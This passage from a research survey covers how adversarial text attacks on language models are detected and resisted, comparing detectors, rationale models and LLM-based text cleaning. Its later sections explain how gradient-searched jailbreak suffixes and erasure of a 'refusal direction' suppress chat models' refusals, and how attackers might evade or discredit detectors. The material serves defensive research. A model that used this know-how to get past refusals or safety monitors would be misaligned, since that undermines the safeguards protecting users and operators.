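GPS often worked on data it was not trained on. A detector trained on Yelp had an F1 score of 0.878 on IMDB, compared with 0.883 on Yelp. But one trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings scored 0.649 against BERT-ATTACK, below the 0.667 that flagging every text would score on a balanced test set.

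### Which label the defender explains

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking words by importance is a poor way to find the altered ones. The attacker chooses words that matter for the original label, but the defender sees only the altered text and its wrong label, so the defender ranks words by their importance to the wrong label. The paper calls this label shift.

Suppose an attack replaces "awful" with "frightful" and a classifier now labels a bad review positive. "Frightful" may still count slightly against the positive label, but less than "awful" did. A defender who looks for the words that support "positive" would miss it and flag unchanged words instead.

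The objection is weaker for gradient size. With two labels, switching from one label to the other multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor and reverses its sign, so the order of the sizes stays the same. With more labels, as on AG News, the order can change. Even with two labels, the gradient at the altered text can differ from the gradient the attacker saw.

RTD-Guard avoids the problem by looking for signs of replacement instead of importance. It uses the discriminator from the language model ELECTRA, which was trained to spot words that another model had replaced, to estimate the probability that each token is a replacement. RTD-Guard then masks the most suspicious tokens together and runs the victim model once more. The score is the squared change in the victim's confidence, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 gives 0.36 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 0.0025. If the score is above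 a set threshold, RTD-Guard flags the input as adversarial.

RTD-Guard needs only two queries to the victim model and no access to its gradients. GPS needs that access unless the defender uses a substitute model. Zhu and colleagues report that ELECTRA located altered words better than gradient attribution did, and that RTD-Guard outperformed earlier detectors, including WDR, FGWS and GradMask. This comparison isn't independent, because they designed RTD-Guard.

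### TextShield and the repair of altered text

Shen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting attributions to reveal an attack. Suppose an attacker lowers a loss L, which measures how far the model is from the wrong label the attacker wants, by moving each word embedding w a small step r against the gradient:

w′ = w − r × ∂L/∂w = w − r × (∂L/∂F) × (∂F/∂w)

Here F is the model's confidence in a label. The factor ∂L/∂F is the same for every word, and ∂F/∂w is the word's saliency, so words with high saliency move furthest. Shen and colleagues conclude that saliency may be key to detecting adversarial text.

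The derivation assumes an attacker who can change embeddings freely, but TextFooler is limited to synonyms and doesn't use gradients. The formula also describes saliency in the original text, which the defender never sees. The derivation therefore makes the method plausible, but doesn't show that saliency will look unusual after the attack.

TextShield computes word importance in four ways: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two methods that work backward through the network layer by layer. A separate recurrent network processes each set of scores, and a final layer combines their outputs. Shen and colleagues trained the detector without examples from the attack they were testing, which is a stricter test than GPS's main experiment. Across four attacks on BERT and three datasets, its F1 scores ranged from 89.9 to 97.5. The WDR scores they report, from 85.7 to 95.9, come from an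 earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

Shen and colleagues report an F1 score of 95.1 for TextFooler on AG News, while Tuck and Verma measured an accuracy of 89.3%. The victim models differ, and Tuck and Verma had to rebuild TextShield from its description because they could not obtain the code. Either could have lowered their result.

When the detector raises an alarm, TextShield also tries to repair the text. It replaces words whose gradient score exceeds a threshold with their most common synonyms, then classifies the new version. With BERT as the victim, accuracy changed as follows:

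| Dataset | Unaltered texts, no defence | Unaltered texts, TextShield | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% | 88.3% | 28.0% | 86.5% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.0% | 45.5% | 89.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 76.0% | 10.0% | 64.5% |

Importance helps to choose which words to repair. When Shen and colleagues replaced all nouns and verbs instead, accuracy on adversarial texts was about 6 to 7 points lower, and when they replaced rare words, it was about 7 to 11 points lower. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using common synonyms, whichever words they replace.

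TextShield is weaker when an attack rewrites whole sentences. Against two such attacks, its F1 scores were between 76.9 and 81.4.

### Alert-ME

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) describes a similar system, since renamed Alert-ME, which can also refer a text to a person. The system multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, drops negative values and averages over the attention heads. It also uses the average gradients by themselves. Sabir and colleagues call these integrated gradients, but they use no baseline or path between two inputs, so completeness doesn't apply.

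The system reduces these scores to summary statistics, such as their mean, variance and entropy, and adds statistics on word frequency. An ensemble of decision trees then classifies the text as adversarial or not. Sabir and colleagues tested the system on BERT and RoBERTa with four datasets. Its median Matthews correlation was 0.846, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The paper gives false alarm rates of 0.6% to 5%, but its own results include 7.6% for RoBERTa on IMDB. It also appears to understate how many attacks the detector missed. For BERT on AG News, it reports a miss rate of 9.8%, which seems to be the average error over adversarial and unaltered texts. The detector's average accuracy on the two kinds of text (its balanced accuracy) was 90.2%, and it correctly passed 99.1% of the unaltered texts. It must therefore have caught about 2 × 90.2 − 99.1 = 81.3% of the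 attacks and missed nearly 19%.

To repair a text, the system tries replacements for the suspicious words and favours those that move the classifier away from its current label. It counts a repair as successful if the label has changed and the detector no longer raises an alarm. This makes sense when the text is adversarial, but after a false alarm the original label was probably correct, so changing it is likely to introduce an error.

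If the repair fails, the system can refer the text to an analyst. Median accuracy was over 86% for each attack, including 87% for one the detector had not seen in training. But this measure counts a wrong label as a success if the system referred the text to an analyst, so a high score may still leave the analyst with a lot of work.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Sabir and colleagues report that Alert-ME beat WDR in 53 of 56 combinations of dataset, model and attack. In their tests, WDR's average accuracy was 68.8% with BERT and 66.6% with RoBERTa.

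In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) retested WDR and FGWS against a synonym attack without proposing a rival detector. WDR scored 92% to 94% on AG News but only 55% to 77% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews. FGWS varied less, scoring between 82% and 92% in most settings. A single average can hide large differences between datasets, and WDR's results vary widely depending on who tests it and how.

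TextShield has had no comparable independent test. Sabir and colleagues wanted to include it but, like Tuck and Verma, could not find its code.

### How many alarms are real

All these tests use far more adversarial texts than a real service would probably receive. Suppose a share π of incoming texts is adversarial, and a detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of its alarms that are real is

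πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In a hypothetical example, a website receives 100,000 posts, of which 1% are adversarial. A detector catches 900 of the 1,000 adversarial posts (90%) and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 99,000 others (10%). About 8% of its 10,800 alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary posts, 90% of its alarms would be correct.

A false alarm rate of 10% is realistic or even optimistic. On a balanced test set, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to twice the overall error, so with GPS's 88.7% accuracy the two rates total 22.6%. Tuck and Verma also report precision and recall for the version that uses integrated gradients. At its most accurate setting, that version caught 92% of attacks, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 27% of unaltered texts. If 1% of texts were adversarial, about 3% of the texts it flagged would be adversarial.

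Rusert's results on unaltered texts imply that WDR's false alarm rates are 11% to 15% on AG News and 23% to 45% on Rotten Tomatoes. Alert-ME's rates are much lower, and its lowest is 0.6%, for RoBERTa on Yelp. At that rate, about 60% of alarms would be real if 1% of texts were adversarial. But in a later test of the whole system, Alert-ME's detector wrongly flagged a median of 11.5% of unaltered texts.

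An operator who raises the threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. If the hypothetical detector cut its false alarm rate to 1% and still caught 90% of attacks, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

Whether automatic repair is worthwhile also depends on how common adversarial texts are. On IMDB, TextShield raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's texts by 58.5 points but lowered it by 4 points on unaltered texts. If 1% of reviews were adversarial, overall accuracy would fall by about 3.4 points. TextShield would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 6% were adversarial. A service might still accept lower overall accuracy if a successful attack did much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

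The adversarial half of these test sets also contains only successful attacks, because Tuck and Verma discarded every altered text that failed to fool the victim model, as researchers usually do. A real service would receive failed attempts too, and the results don't show whether the detector would flag them. Some of the altered texts may also have changed in meaning. When Shen and colleagues had people check a sample, 93% of TextFooler's texts still deserved their original label.

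### Attackers who know about the detector

TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug are designed only to change the classifier's label, not to avoid detection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and looks for a text that fools the classifier without raising an alarm. Few text detectors have been tested against adaptive attacks. Tuck and Verma's transfer experiments and Alert-ME's test on an unseen attack show how detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. This is an easier test because the attacker still doesn't try to evade the detector.

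Attackers can deliberately alter attributions, which is a particular concern for detectors that rely on them. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could target either the classifier or its attributions. They expected it to be harder to fool both at once, but did not test an attack designed to do so. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019), which detects attacks from a different kind of attribution, leaves attacks adapted to its detector to future work. It notes that they would not be trivial, because the attribution is not differentiable and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The lack of a gradient doesn't guarantee safety, however, because TextFooler works without gradients.

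An attacker may also want the detector to raise alarms. Rusert altered texts so that the detector reported an attack even though the classifier still gave the right label. A moderator who keeps seeing such alarms may stop trusting the detector, or the operator may switch it off. The detectors' accuracy fell by between 20 and 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset, while the classifiers' accuracy held steady or rose. Rusert's defence checks the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm. It requires no retraining and restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to evade it too.

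## Models that select or state their reasons before they answer

A rationale model selects the words or sentences it will use before it makes a prediction, whereas detectors built on attributions identify which words mattered after a classifier has read the whole text. The model's rationalizer makes the selection, and its predictor receives only the selected text. If the rationalizer leaves out a sentence that an attacker added, that sentence can't mislead the predictor.

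For a text x, the rationalizer R produces a mask z, which has a 1 for each word or sentence it keeps and a 0 for each one it drops. The predictor C then gives the label

ŷ = C(z ⊙ x), where z = R(x)

and z ⊙ x is the part of the text that remains. The selection is faithful in one respect that attributions are not, because no other text reaches the predictor. But the rationalizer has read everything, and the mask doesn't explain why it chose those words.

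### Five tasks with an added sentence

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, compared two rationale models with an ordinary BERT that reads the full text. Each rationale model uses one BERT to select and another to predict, and they train the two together. The first, VIB, minimises

E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term penalises wrong predictions from the selected text. The second keeps the chance of selecting each word or sentence close to a preset level, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The other model, SPECTRA, chooses its mask without random sampling and has a fixed limit on how much text it can select.

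In three of the tasks, models select sentences: FEVER (checking a claim against a passage), MultiRC (judging whether an answer to a question is right) and SQuAD. In the other two, they select words from reviews of how a beer looks and how clean a hotel is.

Each attack adds one sentence at the beginning or end of the text. Adding random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points. The third kind of attack adds an adversarial sentence, which for the first three tasks is an altered copy of the claim or question, much as in AddSent. For a favourable beer review, it might be "The tea looks horrible." The table shows scores before and after the adversarial attack, averaged over the two positions.

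| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because they lose fewer points when attacked. The result is less impressive if one compares scores under attack. On MultiRC the three models end within a point of each other, and the rationale models lose less mainly because they start lower. On SQuAD both rationale models end below the ordinary BERT. Both end clearly ahead only on beer reviews, although VIB also leads by almost five points on FEVER.

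### When the rationalizer selects the attack

The rationalizer often selects the added adversarial sentence. On FEVER, with that sentence at the beginning, VIB selected it in 56% of cases. VIB keeps 40% of the sentences there, so random selection would have included it about 40% of the time. On MultiRC, VIB keeps 20% of the sentences and selected the adversarial one in 35.8% of cases. The rationalizer therefore seems more likely to select the adversarial sentence than an average one, probably because that sentence resembles the claim or question.

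VIB's accuracy on FEVER was 91.1% when it selected the real evidence but not the attack, 83.3% when it selected both, and 73.6% when it selected only the attack. This may be partly because the evidence is easier to find in easier examples.

The attack's effect depends heavily on its position. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the attack came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned from the dataset to favour certain positions. VIB also keeps 70% of the sentences on SQuAD, so it can exclude little.

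On hotel reviews, how often VIB selected the adjective in the added sentence depended on the word. It selected the adjective 98.5% of the time when the sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", but only 50% of the time with "old" and "new". The rationalizer has learned to treat "dirty" and "clean" as evidence about a hotel's cleanliness, apparently regardless of what they describe. On beer reviews, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

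The average share of the attack sentence that a model selects can hide this failure. On hotel reviews, VIB selected only 18.4% of the attack sentence on average, yet its accuracy fell by almost 35 points. A model that selects only "dirty" from "My car is dirty" has selected just 25% of the sentence, but that is the word that misleads the model.

### Training on rationales marked by people

Chen and colleagues trained a version of VIB to select the relevant sentences, which people had marked in FEVER and MultiRC. For SQuAD, they used the sentence containing the answer. This version lost more points under attack than VIB without this training: 8.8 instead of 5.2 on FEVER, 5.0 instead of 1.8 on MultiRC and 30.0 instead of 20.6 on SQuAD.

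However, most of the extra loss comes from a higher starting score, because the marked rationales improved performance on ordinary texts but made almost no difference on attacked ones. Under attack, the two versions scored 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 each on SQuAD.

Training on human rationales made the rationalizer select the attack sentence more often, with the rate rising from 56% to 88% on FEVER and from 35.8% to 58.7% on MultiRC. A plausible reason is that the sentences people mark as rationales usually resemble the claim or question, so the rationalizer learns to select similar sentences, including the attack. Agreement with human rationales on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to what a rationalizer will select under attack.

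Training the rationalizer to leave out inserted text worked better. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the model for selecting them. On FEVER, this reduced how often VIB selected the attack from 56% of cases to about 9%, and raised its accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%. For the version trained on human rationales, accuracy under attack rose from 81.4% to 86.1%. The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the passages, so the models had not simply memorised the attack.

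All of these attacks add text and use no knowledge of how the model works. Chen and colleagues chose them because a rationalizer can only leave text out, and because they expected strong gradient-based attacks to break every model. If an attacker swaps a word inside the evidence, the predictor still needs the altered sentence. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes another defence, which trains the rationalizer on adversarial examples so that its mask leaves out the adversarial text. The paper itself studies attacks on the selection. In a rationale model, such an attack changes what the predictor reads, so a changed explanation can't be dismissed as a fault of the attribution method.

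### ExplainableGuard

Large language models can write out their reasons instead of selecting words. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, put one in front of the classifier to find and undo adversarial edits. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, receives the text with instructions to check it in four stages:

1. Characters, for misspellings, lookalike letters and invisible symbols.
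2. Words, for odd synonyms and suspicious insertions or deletions.
3. Structure, for strange sentences and hidden commands.
4. Meaning, for shifts that don't fit the context.

It then decides whether the text is adversarial and returns a cleaned version with a short explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo classifies the cleaned text.

The attacks came from PromptAttack, which uses a language model to write the adversarial texts. The table gives the attack success rate on texts that GPT-3.5-turbo classified correctly before the attack. The task in RTE is to decide whether one text follows from another, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. The few-shot attack uses a few examples, and Guan and colleagues did not run it on IMDB.

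| Dataset | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, defended | Few-shot attack, no defence | Few-shot attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 40.9% | 75.2% | 48.6% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 10.3% |
| QQP | 21.5% | 18.6% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| IMDB | 38.7% | 30.1% | – | – |

On RTE, the cleaning stops well over half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It helps much less on QQP, and nearly half of the few-shot attacks on SST-2 still succeed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the reported protection on SST-2 is better with LLAMOS, an earlier defence that also cleans text with a language model but gives no explanations.

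The ExplainableGuard paper reports no results for unaltered texts, so the harm from false alarms is unknown. In one IMDB example, a mostly favourable review ends with "I hate the movie", and ExplainableGuard changes "hate" to "love" because the rest of the review is positive. The change was probably right, but a real reviewer can like most of a film and still dislike it overall. The example also suggests that DeepSeek-Reasoner sometimes judges the sentiment itself and edits the text to match. If so, an operator might do just as well by having it classify the review directly.

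### Are the stated reasons the cause of the cleaning?

The ablation compares ExplainableGuard with a version that uses the same prompt without the step-by-step reasoning. Two people rated the explanations from both versions for 40 successful defences, ten from each dataset, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.09 | 2.99 |
| Specificity | 3.92 | 3.02 |
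| Usefulness against similar attacks | 3.50 | 2.89 |
| Conciseness | 3.23 | 3.62 |
| Would trust it on similar texts | 72.5% | 42.5% |

An item counts as trusted if either of the two raters said yes, so the trust figures would probably be lower if both had to agree.

These ratings show that people prefer the explanations written with reasoning. Guan and colleagues don't report the attack success rate without reasoning, so it's unclear whether reasoning also improves the cleaning. The ratings covered only successful defences, so we also don't know whether a reader could tell from the explanation that the cleaning had failed.

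Some of ExplainableGuard's published explanations are wrong even though the corrections are right. It changes "gaol" to "goal" in a question about New Year's resolutions and calls the two words homophones, but "gaol" is pronounced like "jail". Another text describes a plot to kill a four-year-old "gurl", and ExplainableGuard explains the misspelling as a likely attempt to get past child-safety filters. That motive sounds plausible, but the experiment had no such filter, and the attack was meant to change GPT-3.5-turbo's answer on RTE. Neither correction needed its explanation, since noticing the misspelled word would have been enough.

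Cleaning text with a language model can also make accuracy much worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, had Llama-3.1-8B repair passages with typing errors before answering yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote content that the questions depended on. When the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did the repairs, accuracy recovered fully in one of four conditions and didn't change in the other three. Some errors also can't be detected. A mistyped number, for example, is usually still a valid number, and reasoning about the text can't recover the original.

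### Written reasoning under attack

ExplainableGuard's ablation did not measure how written reasoning affects the success of attacks, but Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) did in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*. They gave GPT-4o ten reference texts for each question and hid an attacker's instruction in one of them. Accuracy fell from 60% to as low as 3% with an ordinary prompt, but stayed at 50% when the prompt included a few examples of structured, defensive reasoning. This is direct evidence that such a prompt can protect a model, although the examples may also have helped simply by warning it that a reference could be corrupt.

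In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them on the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. On ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether a request breaks a content policy, longer reasoning did not reliably help.

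Reasoning may not help a model that only has to detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested several Gemini, Claude and GPT models with reasoning on and off, and every model detected attacks better with it off. However, the tests allowed only short reasoning, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and the "low" setting for GPT.

Irrelevant sentences can still mislead models that reason at length. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek V3 to search for distracting sentences, then added them to maths problems for stronger reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, the sentences that could triple error rates included a remark that cats sleep most of their lives.

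*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether written reasoning determines the answer. The researchers swapped the reasoning that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote for original maths problems with the reasoning it wrote for attacked versions of them.

| Question | Reasoning from the original question | Reasoning from the attacked question |
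|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 35.3% |
| Attacked | 70.3% | 32.3% |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which reasoning the model receives. The attack therefore works by corrupting the reasoning, and supplying sound reasoning cancels its effect. This is not very surprising, because a full solution usually contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. Still, swapping the reasoning in this way would show whether ExplainableGuard's analysis affects its cleaning.

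The same study compares written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model works through lists of numbers instead of words. A five-token adversarial prefix lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 77.3% to 61.4% for a small DeepSeek model that writes its reasoning. Five latent models fell from between 24% and 56% to below 5%. In three latent models that handle images, replacing the intermediate states with zeros usually changed accuracy very little, so steps that look like reasoning can have little to do with the answer.

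Typing errors, by contrast, lowered accuracy more when the model wrote out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues altered one letter in 10% of the words to imitate such errors, and tested GPT-5.4 on four sets of 100 questions. Its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. The result was reversed on one of the four sets, which tested everyday physical knowledge. With only 400 questions in total, the gap of almost six points between the two settings under attack is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

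A model can lose more accuracy to damaged text when it reasons, yet still answer more of the damaged questions correctly than it would without reasoning. When GPT-4o answered arithmetic questions directly, swapping neighbouring letters lowered its accuracy from 42% to 40%. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. GPT-5.4's result is more worrying because with reasoning its drop was larger and its accuracy on damaged text was also lower.

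The effect of reasoning also differs between models. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) broke up words in legal documents and asked models to find what was missing. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Models don't always follow their written reasoning as closely as Qwen3-0.6B did. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of several open models partway through and found that the models usually recovered, and that larger ones did so more reliably. Many disturbances led the model to express doubt, which helped it recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. ExplainableGuard's raters saw only the short explanation that the system gives at the end, which reads as a confident verdict in the published examples.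 Even if the longer reasoning improves the cleaning, that explanation may leave out the part that helped.

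## Adversarial suffixes on chat models, examined from the inside

A model's written reasons may leave out what drove its answer, so some researchers measure its internal activity directly. They have studied adversarial suffixes this way. An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually gibberish to a reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make a chat model comply despite its training to refuse. Any prompt that has this effect is called a jailbreak.

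Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their gradient-guided search, which builds on HotFlip and universal triggers, looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that begins this way tends to go on to comply. The suffix leaves the request intact, and a reader would still expect a refusal, so these attacks are clearer cases of adversarial text than many synonym swaps.

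Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial systems of the time. Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, an open model used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Knockout, patching and the refusal direction

The software around a chat model adds template tokens to the user's text. These are fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins, so a few of them always sit between the suffix and the reply. At each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which every layer updates. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request before it and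 can act only on the template tokens and the reply.

In attention knockout, a researcher blocks one group of tokens from passing information to another. If a jailbreak then fails, it needed that route. Activation patching tests whether particular activations are enough to make a jailbreak succeed. The researcher copies them from a run in which the jailbreak succeeded into one in which it failed, and checks whether the second run now succeeds.

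The third tool is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They average the activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones, and take the difference:

v = mean(a for harmful requests) − mean(a for harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, that controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also found that adversarial suffixes keep the direction from spreading through the model.

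A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, though those for related kinds lay closer together. Pushing the model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones.

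*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further findings from 2025. Whole families of directions can each control refusal. Harmfulness and refusal also have separate directions, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. If the second finding holds widely, a safeguard could look for the harmfulness signal even when the model doesn't refuse.

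### Where the suffix acts

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used knockout and patching in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They worked mainly on Google's Gemma2-2B and repeated the most important tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma2 they generated 1,200 suffixes, each fitted to a single request, then paired each with all 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts.

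Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. This is measured on a single model, so a highly universal suffix may still fail on every other model.

The knockout test used 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the suffix from each later part of the text in turn. Blocking it from the template tokens made nearly all the jailbreaks fail, while blocking it from the opening words of the reply only occasionally made one fail.

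The first result is not surprising by itself, because without the suffix the template tokens receive little besides a harmful request, which the model normally refuses. The second is more informative, because the suffix could have acted on the reply directly, but the attack mostly worked without that direct effect.

To test whether the suffix only supplies the reply's agreeable first words, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with agreement and blocked the same route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix does more at the template tokens than supply those words.

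They then patched 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run to the failed one restored the jailbreak in most cases. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply worked slightly better, and extending it further added little. The patch is less specific than the knockout because it copies everything that attention delivered to those positions. But both prompts contain the same request, so most of the difference between them must come from the suffix.

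### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the suffix. In each layer, the output of attention at that token is a sum of vectors, one for each token it reads from. Let y be the whole sum and y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of T is

D(T) = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so the sum is (4, 0). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75 and the request has 4/16 = 0.25. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, much as integrated gradients add up to the change in a model's output. A group of tokens whose vector points against the total gets a negative score.

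The request kept a substantial share of the total when the suffix was meaningless filler. With an adversarial suffix, the request's share began to shrink after layer 7, and the suffix accounted for nearly all of the total in some later layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

To find out whether this dominance is unusual, they compared adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of text added to 30 harmful requests, including random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the adversarial suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others. The hand-written jailbreak is the most useful control because its lower score suggests that a jailbreak can work without hijacking to this degree.

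Unlike an attention weight, dominance accounts for the content each token passes on. It still shares the weakness that Bastings and Filippova pointed out in attention weights, because by the later layers a suffix token may carry information from the request, and all of it is counted toward the suffix's score. The request's score may therefore understate its influence. Some information about the request must get through, since the model answers it.

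### Dominance and the number of requests a suffix works on

Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of requests and compared it with the suffix's universality. The two were uncorrelated in the first and last layers and most strongly correlated in layers 18 to 21. At layer 20, the Spearman correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). They picked the layer using ten requests and found similar values on twenty others, so the choice of layer can't explain the result.

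A correlation of 0.55 leaves many exceptions. The most universal suffixes all had high dominance, but so did some that weren't universal. High dominance seems necessary for a suffix to be widely effective, but it doesn't fully explain why the suffix works.

The correlation remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused, so suffixes that work on many requests have higher dominance even where they fail. This result, and the fact that dominance can be measured without a reply, suggest that the correlation doesn't arise merely because dominance rises whenever the model is about to comply.

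They also show that the same insight can be used to strengthen attacks.

### Suppressing the dominance

The proposed defence weakens the strongest links from the user's text to the template tokens. For each prompt, it selects the 1% of the user tokens' contributions to the template tokens that have the highest attention weights, and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. It needs no training and works without information about whether a prompt contains a suffix or where the suffix starts.

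The table shows the attack success rate on 1,500 prompts with adversarial suffixes, followed by two measures of ordinary performance. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows everyday instructions, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
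| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues write that the defence cuts attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 10, but these figures give a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. Because the starting rates are identical, they appear to have assembled the prompts to give a 60% success rate, so that figure doesn't measure how often a typical suffix works.

The defence lowers scores on either measure by at most about two points. But it changed what the models wrote. Their replies to AlpacaEval instructions scored 0.55 to 0.70 for word overlap with the original replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this change minimal, which seems an understatement, although the quality of the replies hardly fell.

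This defence treats every prompt alike, so it gives all users slightly worse answers, whereas a detector blocks some harmless users. That may be preferable when attacks are rare, provided that a slightly worse answer does less harm than a refusal.

The knockout removed all contact between the suffix and the template tokens. The defence adds to this causal evidence because it stops most jailbreaks by weakening only a small part of what the user's text contributes. But the test used suffixes made for the undefended models. An adaptive attacker would search against the defended model and might find a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker links. The defence may also do less against hand-written jailbreaks, which depend less on dominance.

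### Why some suffixes transfer

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes but not which way it pushes the model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the direction of the push in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

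They describe each combination of request and suffix with three numbers based on the refusal direction. The first is how strongly the request alone activates that direction. The second, the push, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal. The third, the sideways shift, is how far the suffix moves it at right angles to the refusal direction.

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the request alone produces the activation (5, 2), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 5). The request's alignment with refusal is 5, the suffix's push away from refusal is 5 − 1 = 4, and its sideways shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

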